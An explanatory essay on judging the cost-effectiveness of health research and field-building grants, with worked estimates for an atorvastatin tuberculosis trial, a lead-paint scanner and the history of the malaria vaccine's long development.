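# Judging the Cost-Effectiveness of Research and Field-Building Whose Results Are Years Away

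## What is being compared, and in what units

Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks ways of spending money by the good each does per dollar. Health economists use it to choose among treatments, and over the past two decades some philanthropic funders have used it to choose among charities. It works best when benefits come soon and somebody has measured them. It suits research poorly, because a vaccine candidate or a young scientific field may help nobody for ten years, or ever. The same money could buy medicine this year, so a funder who wants to do the most good needs a way to compare the two on one scale.

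Two organisations publish enough of their reasoning to make the comparison concrete. GiveWell is a US nonprofit that studies health and poverty programmes in poor countries and directs donors' money to the best ones it finds. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large US funder whose biggest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving pays for much of what GiveWell recommends, and also for scientific research and policy advocacy.

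### Three uses of $1 million

A donor with $1 million could fund a direct intervention, an activity that delivers a known benefit now, such as handing out bed nets. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2026, which will pay for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or about 240 per $1 million. In addition to using evidence from trials, it checked its assumptions about earlier net campaigns against a national survey of malaria infections and paid a Congolese firm to ask households whether the nets had arrived.

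GiveWell also thinks that in the counterfactual, where the grant is not made, 46 million of those 92 million nets would still be distributed. The grant therefore costs $3 per net distributed, but $6 per additional net.

The same $1 million could go instead to a project that aims at a product. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a team developing a cheap portable scanner to detect lead in paint. The scanner helps only if regulators validate its accuracy, national authorities adopt it in countries where lead paint is a serious danger, and those authorities then get the lead out of the paint on sale. Coefficient Giving guessed the probability of each step, multiplied, and got an expected gain of about 23,000 years of healthy life for a grant of $350,000. At that rate $1 million would buy about 66,000 years, though the project didn't need that much money.

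The donor could instead choose field-building, which is spending meant to create researchers, methods and institutions for a subject, with no particular result in view. Suppose the donor supports ten young scientists for a year at $100,000 each. Some will leave the subject, some will publish work that nobody uses, and one may, fifteen years later, train someone who invents something. Even when field-building succeeds, credit is hard to assign. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes its early grants to the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser zoning rules so that cities can build more homes. Coefficient Giving was the movement's first major funder, at a time when earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed. The movement has since won a state law in California and New York City's largest zoning reform in sixty years. Nobody can measure how much of those victories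 is due to the first grants and how much to activists, legislators and rents.

Funders sometimes assess a nearer target instead of the eventual health gains. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) introduced a scheme under which people with an idea for a new fund can get between $200,000 and $10 million to develop it. Coefficient Giving considers, among other things, whether the new fund could later absorb $100 million or more from other donors. This is a sensible criterion, but it measures capacity, and estimating how much health that capacity would produce requires further guesses.

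The three options also differ in when their benefits arrive. Nets in the Congo last roughly 18 to 24 months and the distribution runs from 2027 to 2029, so the benefit will be nearly over by 2031. Research has a lag, which is the years between paying for it and deployment, when a product or practice is in wide use. Deployment comes after the end of the last trial, sometimes much later. For example, Coefficient Giving has also funded work on malaria using gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a mosquito population over generations. By its own account, this funding has advanced the science but not yet saved a life.

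### Expected value and variance

Funders compare grants with certain and uncertain results by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving gives the example of two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The second grant's expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first, and Coefficient Giving regards the two as equally promising.

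They differ in variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value. The variance is zero for the sure grant and 0.9 × 500² + 0.1 × 4,500² = 2,250,000 for the gamble. The gamble's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is 1,500 deaths, three times the expected value. A funder can spread the risk by making many such bets. Ten independent gambles have a 35% chance of all failing, and fifty have a chance of about half a percent.

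Dilution does not, however, correct an error in the odds, and the 10% figure is only an estimate. If the true chance is 2%, the gamble prevents 100 deaths in expectation and is a fifth as good as the sure grant, but the funder will have great trouble finding this out. A single failure is weak evidence, because the good bet fails 90% of the time and the bad one 98%. Even ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time with good bets, compared with 82% with bad ones. With nets, a survey can correct the estimate within a few years.

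Coefficient Giving concedes part of this. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and notes that failed bets can have their own downsides. Uncertainty can then be a practical reason to prefer the safer grant, even when the riskier one has a higher estimated value. A funder who is neutral about risk could still reason this way if it believed the 10% estimate was probably too high.

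### Healthy years, dollars and the two bars

Deaths prevented are a poor common unit because much illness is not fatal and some deaths take away more years of life than others. Health funders mostly use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* defines the total as years of life lost to early death plus years lived with illness or disability, with the latter weighted by severity. Dying forty years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two.

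Many programmes raise incomes as well as health, so each funder needs an exchange rate between them, and the two funders set it differently. Coefficient Giving's unit is the benefit of one dollar to a person earning $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so it counts a dollar as worth 100 times as much to a person living on $500 a year. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of these units. Dividing a grant's value in units by its cost in dollars gives the social return on investment (SROI), usually written as a multiple such as 2,000x.

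GiveWell's unit is the doubling of one person's consumption for one year. GiveWell assigns 134 units to averting the death of a child between five and nine, 84 to averting a newborn's death, and 2.3 to averting a year of healthy life lost to disability. It then states results as multiples of a benchmark, which is roughly the good done per dollar by giving cash to people at the extreme poverty line. According to GiveWell (2026), the benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for every $330 or so.

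Each funder also sets a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant. GiveWell's has been 6 times its benchmark since May 2026, which by the figures above is about $130 for each healthy year saved from disability. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, or $100 per year of healthy life, on 23 July 2026, as announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Some worked examples, including the lead scanner's, still use the older figures of 2,000x and $50. Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's bar is currently about a third higher.

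Funders' cost-effectiveness bars change with the money available. GiveWell sets its threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that lowering the threshold from 8x to 6x may lead GiveWell to make about $90 million of grants this year that it would otherwise have refused. More funding is coming, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that extra funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the last grant made. A research proposal with an SROI of 1,500x would have failed Coefficient Giving's test in June 2026 and passed it in August, with no change to the research.

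The bar matters for research because it represents what the money would otherwise have done. The alternative is seldom the funder's average grant. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 spending averaged 16 times the benchmark, while its bar was 8 times. A research project that displaces the weakest grant only has to beat the bar, but one that displaces the Congo nets, which GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts at about 16 times the benchmark, has to do about twice as well. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore reach opposite verdicts on a project if one compares it with the weakest alternative and the other with the best.

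None of these units covers everything a donor might care about. DALYs count only people. Coefficient Giving says its support for campaigns against the worst cages has improved the lives of more than 250 million birds a year, but converting that into healthy years requires deciding how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's. There is a similar gap for AI safety work, because its main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe.

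### Strong evidence or large successes

Donors disagree about how to use estimates this uncertain. Some want strong evidence of near-term benefit, both because of the feedback problem described above and because they consider the estimates unreliable. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports GiveWell's view that estimates for speculative work depend on assumptions so hard to pin down that they are a poor guide for comparing approaches. These donors can also point out that the child under the net is alive now, while the person the scanner would help may never exist.

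Others practise what Coefficient Giving calls hits-based giving. They fund many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to justify the total spending. They argue that an idea with strong evidence and obvious appeal has probably been funded already, so the neglected opportunities are among unusual and untested ideas, and that requiring proof in advance would rule out most new work. They cite past successes, such as the research behind the contraceptive pill, but also admit failures. Coefficient Giving lists among its own its advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where the authorities never authorised most of the proposed funding, and many science projects that finished without advancing their field.

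In practice the camps overlap. GiveWell also pays for research. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* counts 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, that were meant to improve later funding decisions. They made up about 9% of the $418 million GiveWell committed that year. For three years GiveWell offered a separate fund to donors who wanted the most certainty, but it now steers donors towards its All Grants Fund, which can pay for pilots and studies (GiveWell, 2026). Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much to value safer grants. Alexander Berger sees some extra value in holding GiveWell's safer grants alongside the risky ones, while Otis Reid thinks the estimates of return already capture that value.

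In 2025, researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving scored samples of each other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's on average. On Coefficient Giving's grants, many of them for policy and research, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. Coefficient Giving warns that different people looked at different grants in the two years, so the growth of the gap may mean little. A threefold gap still matters a good deal when choosing between grants with similar estimates. By Coefficient Giving's own exchange rate, the Congo nets come to about 3,600x and the lead scanner to 6,500x. That difference is less than twofold, smaller than the gap between the two organisations' estimates for grants like the scanner.

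Neither a preference for strong evidence nor a willingness to accept failure can show which option does more good. A well-established effect can be small. Researchers have studied cash transfers to poor households intensively, and GiveWell puts the best-known programme, run by the charity GiveDirectly, at three to four times its benchmark, below its bar of six times. Even estimates based on good evidence can change, and GiveWell's estimate for that programme was a third or a quarter as high until new research came in. A willingness to accept failure makes a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths tolerable, but it makes a 1% chance of preventing the same number equally tolerable, though that is worth a tenth as much. People have relied on these two preferences in the dispute over Wild Animal Initiative, a charity trying to build a science of wild animals' welfare, with nobody able to point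 to a product.

To settle this, a funder has to estimate the odds, starting with research that aims at a named product. The funder lowers the estimated value to account for the lag and for the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) overtakes the research, adds the value of a study's findings to later decisions, and sets a research budget. Field-building comes next because its value has to be estimated from the research it makes possible. The funder then corrects all the estimates for optimism and decides how much risk to take.

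## Estimating the value of a research project that aims at a known product

Research aimed at a known product is the easiest kind to value, because the funder can say who would use the product and roughly what it would do for them. The funder needs to estimate how many people could benefit each year, how much each would gain, what share of them would get the product, and how likely the research is to succeed. The funder also needs to estimate the speed-up, meaning how many years sooner the product would arrive because of the grant, and the cost of everything needed before the product is widely used, including work that other people will pay for.

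Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the formula that staff at Coefficient Giving use: yearly benefit times years of benefit times chance of success, divided by cost. For a research grant it becomes:

SROI = (people × uptake × gain per person) × speed-up × probability of success ÷ total cost

The part in brackets is the benefit from one year of wide use. The funder multiplies it by the speed-up because the grant makes no difference after the date when the product would have arrived anyway. Gradual uptake doesn't change this calculation if the grant moves the whole uptake curve earlier and the number of patients stays constant. If the curve moves three years earlier, for example, the area between the old curve and the new one equals three years at the final level of uptake.

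### A cholesterol drug for tuberculosis

Atorvastatin is a cheap generic cholesterol drug that may also help people with tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Cures Within Reach's *Treating Tuberculosis with the Lipid Lowering Drug Atorvastatin in Nigeria* (2020) describes an early trial funded mainly by that charity. Patients who took atorvastatin with their antibiotics cleared the infection faster, and their chest X-rays showed promising signs of less lung damage. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria $318,450 over two years for the next trial, led by Olufemi Adewole.

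Drug trials come in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 looks for an effect and a suitable dose, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the effect in a larger group. Adewole's new trial belongs to Phase 2, so a Phase 3 trial would still have to follow. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) sets out the estimate behind the grant:

- **People.** The funder took the current number of new cases, assumed a fall of 2% a year for the eight years until a Phase 3 trial ended, and kept only treated patients whose infection responds to standard drugs. That left 5.5 million people a year.
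- **Uptake.** It assumed that 60% would take atorvastatin, or 3.3 million. This is higher than its usual figure because the drug is already cheap and widely available.
- **Gain per person.** About 6% of treated patients die. The funder guessed that the drug would cut this by a tenth, or 0.6 percentage points, which prevents about 19,900 deaths a year. At 27 DALYs per death, that is 539,500 DALYs, worth 54 billion of the funder's units.
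- **Speed-up.** One year, so the total stays at 54 billion.
- **Probability of success.** 40% for the remaining trials together.
- **Cost.** $7 million for all remaining work, of which this trial is about $320,000.

The SROI is 54 billion × 0.4 ÷ 7 million, or about 3,100x, which Coefficient Giving rounds to 3,000x. Its bar at the time was about 2,000x.

Little evidence supports the assumption that the drug would cut mortality by a tenth. The early trial measured effects on bacteria and lungs, and a drug can improve both without saving lives. The later trials may not settle the question either. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial needs about 47,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 6% to 5.4%. Seven million dollars would provide about $150 per patient. A Phase 3 trial on that budget would more likely measure something more common than death, such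 as relapse, and the funder would still have to guess how many lives the drug would save.

### The funder's corrections

More than a year after making the grant, Coefficient Giving published three corrections. It lowered the chance of success to about 30%. It raised the speed-up to about three years, because few other funders were available and it had backed Adewole before his most promising results were out. It also moved the date of impact from 8 to 18 years after the grant, since widespread adoption takes much longer than the last trial.

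Coefficient Giving reported only that the SROI would rise, but its figures let us calculate the increase. If the number of patients falls 2% a year for ten more years, 82% of them (0.98¹⁰) will remain. Without a discount for the delay itself, which the next section covers, the new SROI is 3,086 × (0.30 ÷ 0.40) × 3 × 0.82, or about 5,700x. The table shows the effect of each correction alone.

| Version | Success | Speed-up | Years to wide use | SROI |
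|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 1 year | 8 | 3,100x |
| Lower chance of success only | 30% | 1 year | 8 | 2,300x |
| Later wide use only | 40% | 1 year | 18 | 2,500x |
| Longer speed-up only | 40% | 3 years | 8 | 9,300x |
| Lower chance and later use | 30% | 1 year | 18 | 1,900x |
| All three | 30% | 3 years | 18 | 5,700x |

With a one-year speed-up, the other two corrections would have put the grant just under the 2,000x bar. The case for the grant therefore depended on the length of the speed-up, the number for which the funder had the least evidence.

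The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the answer by 10%, but some inputs are likely to be further off than others. Uptake, estimated at 60%, could be at most two-thirds higher. The chance of success could reasonably be anywhere from about 14% to 35%, on the figures given below. The speed-up could reasonably be anywhere from one year to seven, and only the effect on mortality is comparably uncertain. The speed-up depends on who else would have paid for the trial, and when, so a funder with limited time should spend most of it on that question.

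### Why the funder counts years gained

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a policy of assuming that its money only brings a technology forward and never creates one that would otherwise not have existed. Its post *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* puts the speed-up in most of its research estimates at between two and seven years and calls the exact number highly debatable. Hickman gives a default of five years, with less for busy fields and more for neglected ones.

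The assumption keeps estimates from growing too large. If nobody else would ever have tested atorvastatin against tuberculosis, and cases fell by 2% a year forever, the benefits would add up to 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years' worth, and the corrected SROI would be about 95,000x. Almost any research grant would look superb if estimated this way, so the funder could not use the estimates to choose among them.

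The assumption is too cautious when no one else has a reason to do the work. No company can expect to earn back the cost of a large trial of a generic drug, and some diseases attract little funding. Coefficient Giving's *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (2025) found that research spending relative to the harm a disease does varies tenfold or more between diseases, often without good reason. For the most neglected diseases, the true speed-up may be decades.

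It is too generous when someone else is close to doing the same work. EDCTP, a partnership of European and African countries that funds clinical trials, has backed StatinTB, a trial in which patients take atorvastatin for 12 weeks after they finish their antibiotics. StatinTB differs from Adewole's trial because it looks at inflammation and scarring after treatment, but it shows that Coefficient Giving was not the only possible funder of research on statins in tuberculosis. A positive result from StatinTB might well have led someone to fund a trial like Adewole's.

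Faster research can also fail to get a treatment to patients sooner. Finishing Phase 2 three years early helps only if Phase 3 then starts three years early, and that depends on another funder's budget. Researchers in the ATORTUB trial are looking for the best dose of atorvastatin to add to standard treatment, according to TrialX's *ATORvastatin in Pulmonary TUBerculosis*, and no one can design a confirmatory trial without that answer. Finally, a better treatment may arrive first, a possibility Coefficient Giving says it left out of its estimate. If a new drug regimen cut tuberculosis deaths by half before 2042, the three years gained would be worth half as much.

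### Other people's money

The $320,000 grant was about 4.5% of the $7 million that the whole programme would cost. The funder divides the full benefit by the total cost, which is the same as crediting the grant with 4.5% of the benefit. Dividing by the grant alone would have given an original SROI of 67,500x. On the original figures, the grant's share of the expected benefit is about 9,900 healthy years, or roughly 365 deaths prevented.

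The result then depends on what the later stages cost. A standard source is the Portfolio-to-Impact model, which gives costs, durations and success rates for each type of product. Terry, Yamey and colleagues built it for a research programme hosted by the World Health Organization (*Funding global health product R&D*, 2018). Young, Bekele and colleagues updated it with data from the Gates Foundation (*Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, 2020). For an existing drug with a new use, they put Phase 2 at $5.8 million and Phase 3 at $17.6 million, a total of $23.4 million. Terry and colleagues give a range of $10 million to $25 million for Phase 3 alone, excluding manufacturing, registration and safety monitoring after launch.

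Replacing the $7 million cost with $23.4 million lowers the corrected SROI from 5,700x to 1,700x, below the funder's 2,000x bar for the grant. That figure is too low, though, because it includes the full cost of a Phase 3 trial that nobody will run if Phase 2 fails. With the model's 46% chance of passing Phase 2, the expected cost is 5.8 + 0.46 × 17.6 = $13.9 million, and the SROI is about 2,900x. Coefficient Giving's formula has the same bias, which on its own figures partly offsets a cost estimate that looks low.

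Counting all costs also treats a government's dollar as if it would otherwise have done as much good as the funder's own, though often it would have done less. *Cost-effectiveness of vaccines*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum that also counts all costs, estimates that the true value might be 25% to 100% higher because of this effect.

### Credit shares in the lead-scanner estimate

When nobody knows what the other parties will spend, Coefficient Giving assigns itself a share of the credit by judgement. Its estimate for the portable lead scanner is the clearest example. The funder valued the whole burden of lead on children born each year in low- and middle-income countries at 2.3 trillion units. It then multiplied four figures:

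- a 50% chance that the project would validate the scanner well enough for it to become a reference method;
- 5% for paint's share of lead exposure;
- 20% for the share of the burden in countries that would adopt the method;
- 32% for the cut in leaded paint in those countries.

The product is 0.16% of the burden, or about 3.65 billion units a year. Eight years of speed-up make it 29 billion.

Coefficient Giving then credits only 10% of this to the scanner's development, because regulators also have to use the method and advocates have to press for it. It counts 80% of that as its own share. That leaves 2.3 billion units, which, divided by a project cost of about $350,000, gives 6,500x. If the $350,000 is the cost of the whole project, as the post says, the factor of 80% is unnecessary and the estimate is slightly too low.

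The estimate depends far more on the 10% share of credit. If credit were proportional to spending, a 10% share for a $350,000 project would imply that everyone else spends only about $3 million on inspectors, laboratories, campaigns and enforcement, across countries that carry a fifth of the burden. If they spent $35 million, the share would be about 1% and the SROI about 650x. Coefficient Giving could argue for a larger share than this because much of the other spending is salaried time that governments would otherwise have used less well. It calls the 10% speculative and gives a range of 5% to 20%.

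The funder got the 32% cut by assuming that scanning would remove 20% of the leaded paint made by licensed manufacturers, who have 60% of the market, and 50% of that made by small informal producers, who have the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the benefit therefore comes from producers who work outside the regulatory system, although the scanner is a tool for regulators. If scanning removed none of the informal producers' leaded paint, the SROI would be about 2,400x.

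### How often drugs and vaccines succeed

A funder can start estimating a project's chance of success from the record of earlier trials. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, tracked more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015, counting each use of a drug against one disease as a separate programme. They found that 13.8% of company programmes entering Phase 1 ended in approval, with rates of 3.4% for cancer and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives a lower overall rate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, and a rate of 8.4% for infectious diseases.

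| Source and product | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, all drugs | 66% | 58% | 59% | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, infectious disease | 70% | 58% | 75% | 25.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, infectious-disease vaccines | 77% | 58% | 85% | 33.4% |
| Chancellor, all drugs | 47% | 28% | 50% | 6.7% |
| Young and colleagues, existing drug, new use | 59% | 46% | 68% | 18% |
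| Young and colleagues, simple vaccine | 68% | 46% | 71% | 22% |
| Young and colleagues, vaccine for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria | 50% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Chancellor's Phase 3 figure here combines a 55% chance of passing the trials with a 92% chance of approval afterwards. The last column for Young and colleagues is the product of the chances of success in their three phases and stops at the end of Phase 3.

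Some of the disagreement comes from changes in the industry and some from how success is counted. Chancellor reports that Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for signs of efficacy earlier and drop weak drugs sooner, which is good management. More recently, IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, reported steady success rates overall and a 75% pass rate in Phase 1 for small companies' AI-enabled programmes. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites 80–90% for AI-discovered drugs in Phase 1 but only about 40% in Phase 2, from a sample of about sixty molecules. None of this matters much for atorvastatin, because its safety was already well known.

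Success rates also depend on whether one counts trials or programmes. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* found documented progress to the next stage after only 35.8% of 1,618 vaccine trials, far below the phase rates of Wong and colleagues. But a programme typically runs two or three trials in a phase, and it can advance when only one of them progresses.

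Atorvastatin had one encouraging Phase 2 trial behind it and another to come. Its chance of getting from Phase 2 to approval is 14% on Chancellor's average, 31% in the Portfolio-to-Impact model and 35% on the infectious-disease figures of Wong and colleagues. Putting these into the corrected estimate gives SROIs from about 2,700x to 6,600x. Coefficient Giving's revised 30% is close to the model's figure, but that figure may be too high for atorvastatin. Terry and colleagues derived the model's rates for repurposed drugs from reformulations, which are new versions of existing drugs, and a slow-release pill is much more likely to succeed than a heart drug for a lung infection. Young and colleagues also lowered the chance of Phase 3 success for new tuberculosis drugs from about 70% to 50%, on the Gates Foundation's advice, but did not lower it for repurposed drugs.

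A vaccine's estimated chance of success can change thirtyfold depending on which past projects it is compared with. Applying the 33% average to a tuberculosis vaccine would ignore decades of failure against tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. Using the 1% rate, Young and colleagues expected the 41 HIV vaccine candidates of 2017 to yield about half a successful vaccine on average. They estimated that raising the expected number to one would take another 125 candidates and $2.8 billion.

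### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the chances of successive steps is correct only if each chance already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of truly working. A drug that works has an 80% chance of passing Phase 2 and the same chance of passing Phase 3, while a useless one has a 10% chance of passing Phase 2 and a 5% chance of passing Phase 3. Taken separately, the overall chances of passing the two phases are 38% and 35%, which multiply to 13%. The real chance of passing both is 26%, because a drug that has passed Phase 2 is probably one that works. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* makes the same point about real programmes. In its simulations, each decision filters the drugs that go forward, so the odds of passing a later phase are calculated by the model and not fixed in advance.

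Published phase success rates are already conditional on passing the earlier phases, because only candidates that pass one phase enter the next. Guessed rates often are not, and the error grows with the number of steps. Multiplying seven steps at 80% each gives 21%, which is too low if one underlying fact, such as whether a health ministry cares about lead, decides most of them.

Even published success rates can be misleading, because they depend on how unfinished trials and missing records are counted. The three phase rates that Wong and colleagues report multiply to 22.8%, well above their overall rate of 13.8%. This is because a drug in the middle of Phase 3 counts as a success in the first two phases but is left out of the overall rate. The true rate depends on how the unfinished drugs turn out. Missing records have the opposite effect, because when a database has no Phase 2 trial for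 an approved drug, the Phase 2 rate omits that success. Wong and colleagues filled such gaps by assuming that the drug had passed. The older method, which multiplies the observed phase rates without filling gaps, gave 6.9% on the same data, half their estimate.

Correlation between the chance of success and the other inputs is harder to notice, and it usually makes the grant look better than it is, because promising drugs attract other funders. Suppose atorvastatin is equally likely to be in either of two situations. In one, the early results are strong, the chance of success is 50%, and somebody else would have paid for the trial a year later. In the other, the results are weak, the chance is 10%, and somebody else would have paid five years later. The average chance is 30% and the average delay is three years, the same as Coefficient Giving's corrected figures. Multiplying those averages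 gives 0.9 expected years, but the correct figure is the average of 0.5 × 1 and 0.1 × 5, which is 0.5 years. The SROI drops from 5,700x to about 3,200x, although neither average has changed.

The same problem weakens tests that vary one input at a time. Coefficient Giving reports that the scanner's SROI stays above 2,000x when any single input is set to the pessimistic end of its range. But regulators who doubt a method will adopt it less and enforce it less. If validation, adoption, both cuts in leaded paint and the credit share are all set to their pessimistic ends, the SROI is about 650x.

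Leaving out a step makes a project look better than it is. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, notes that bringing a vaccine to market is only the first step to impact. For atorvastatin, the 60% uptake might apply only to patients in countries whose guidelines recommend the drug. The estimate should then also include the chance of a recommendation, and if that chance were 70%, the corrected SROI would be about 4,000x. An estimate can also leave out the time a step takes, as Coefficient Giving's first estimate did with the ten years for adoption.

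## How long research takes to reach use, and what the delay costs

Research funders have to guess when anyone will benefit from the work they fund. The date matters because the problem may have shrunk by then, and because many funders give distant benefits less weight than immediate ones. Coefficient Giving changed its estimate for atorvastatin from 8 years after the grant to 18. Published evidence on lags would have been of limited help, because researchers measure lags from different starting points to different endpoints.

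### Where the clock starts and stops

People in health research often say that new evidence takes 17 years on average to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a 2011 review by Morris, Wooding and Grant, found three sources for the number, each of which had measured something different. The first estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up results from separate studies of each stage. The second started from recent papers on the care of newborns, followed their citations back through four generations, and found 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for three other advances. The third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which was typically 12 years and at most 17.

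Even the sum of stages gives 17 to 23 years rather than a firm 17, because one of its components was a lag of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues suspect that the three figures agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories do not reach back far enough to show much longer lags.

They collected the figures below, except the vaccine figure, which comes from *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), a history in the magazine Works in Progress.

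| Subject | Start | End | Typical lag (range), years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products, including drugs | Academic research | Commercial launch | 7 |
| US drugs, 1980–99 | First tests in people | Marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Successful vaccines | First trial | Approval | 9 |
| Drugs | Synthesis of the chemical | US approval | 11.5 |
| Heart disease research | Publication | British clinical guideline | 13 (9–14) |
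| Much-cited medical treatments | First description | Much-cited paper | 24 (14–44) |
| Drugs, 1970–95 | The science that made the drug possible | Market | 28 (11–67) |

For drugs alone, the lag ranges from under 8 years to 28, depending on where the measurement starts. A funder of Phase 2 trials should use a figure near the short end, and a funder of basic biology one near the long end. Both should add time for adoption, because nearly all these estimates stop at an approval, a guideline or a publication. Only one of the 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed had use in practice as its endpoint. Of seven treatments for heart disease and mental illness, most took more than 17 years to go from first being chosen for testing to the start of national roll-out in the UK.

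Lags also vary by field. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports average lags of 12 years for clinical medicine, 14 for nursing and 19 for dentistry, from an assessment of Hong Kong universities. Farm research seems to be slower. Agricultural economists who study public farm research in the United States usually estimate that its largest effect on productivity comes two decades or more after the spending, with some effect for up to 50 years. They measure from when the money is spent, which is the starting point a funder cares about.

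Policy can shorten or lengthen the delay. US regulators accepted applications for almost all AIDS drugs before large trials had finished, and those drugs had the shortest final phase of any group. Doctors can also adopt treatments before there is evidence for them. They gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no proof that it worked, while clot-dissolving drugs, which did work, took six years to go from a review of the evidence to a standard recommendation.

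These figures all come from research that succeeded. That is the right group for estimating the lag, as long as the probability of success accounts for the failures. But a project still running after twenty years is counted in neither the lag nor the probability of success, so both estimates may make slow fields look better than they are.

### Two malaria vaccines

RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, shows how much the measured delay depends on the starting point. Works in Progress counts 141 years from the discovery of the parasite to the vaccine. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* counts 35 years from the start of the vaccine's own development. (Gavi is the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries.) The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the vaccine 23 years after its first field trial.

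| Period | Event | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s–1997 | Scientists find a target on the parasite and a formulation that works | Science |
| 1998–2009 | Small trials in adults, then in younger and younger children | Money, safety, no marker of protection |
| 2009–2015 | Phase 3 trials | Ordinary trial time |
| 2015–2021 | WHO asks for pilot programmes | Approval, then money |
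| 2021–2024 | WHO recommends RTS,S, then R21; routine vaccination begins | Supply and procedure |
| 2024–2026 | The vaccines reach 25 countries | Money and delivery |

The early delay was mostly scientific. The malaria parasite changes form several times inside the body and has more than 5,000 genes, so nobody knew which of its proteins a vaccine should contain. In the early 1980s a team that included Ruth Nussenzweig identified a protein on the parasite's surface that protective antibodies attach to. The first vaccine made from it protected one volunteer out of six. After more than a dozen further versions, RTS,S protected six out of seven volunteers whom researchers deliberately exposed to infected mosquitoes in 1997.

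Funding then became a bigger constraint on the malaria vaccine RTS,S. A 1998 trial of 300 men in the Gambia found 34% fewer infections over four months, but the manufacturer, GSK, would continue only if somebody else shared the cost. The US Army, which had paid for much of the early work, had lost interest. PATH, a global health nonprofit, provided the funding with money from the Gates Foundation. By 2015 RTS,S had spent 17 years in clinical trials, compared with an average of eight for a vaccine. It had cost more than $550 million, while rotavirus vaccine trials cost $100–200 million.

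Shortage of money explains at most part of the nine extra years. No blood test could show who was protected, so researchers had to repeat field trials in different regions and at different doses. They also tested older children before infants, in case of side effects. Works in Progress describes funding shortfalls at every stage but does not estimate how many years each cause added, and probably nobody could.

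Of the six years between 2015 and WHO's recommendation of the malaria vaccine in October 2021, about four went on preparing to gather more evidence and two on gathering it. The Phase 3 trials had found 56% fewer malaria cases in children vaccinated at 5 to 17 months and 31% fewer in younger infants, and the European regulator gave a favourable opinion in July 2015. WHO held back because more vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones had developed meningitis, more vaccinated girls had died, and there was no direct evidence that the vaccine reduced deaths overall. WHO didn't believe that the vaccine had caused the meningitis, but it wanted pilot programmes to rule this out. Researchers needed four years to raise the money and hire staff, while GSK put its manufacturing on hold. The pilots began in 2019, and in April 2021 two years of data showed no safety problem.

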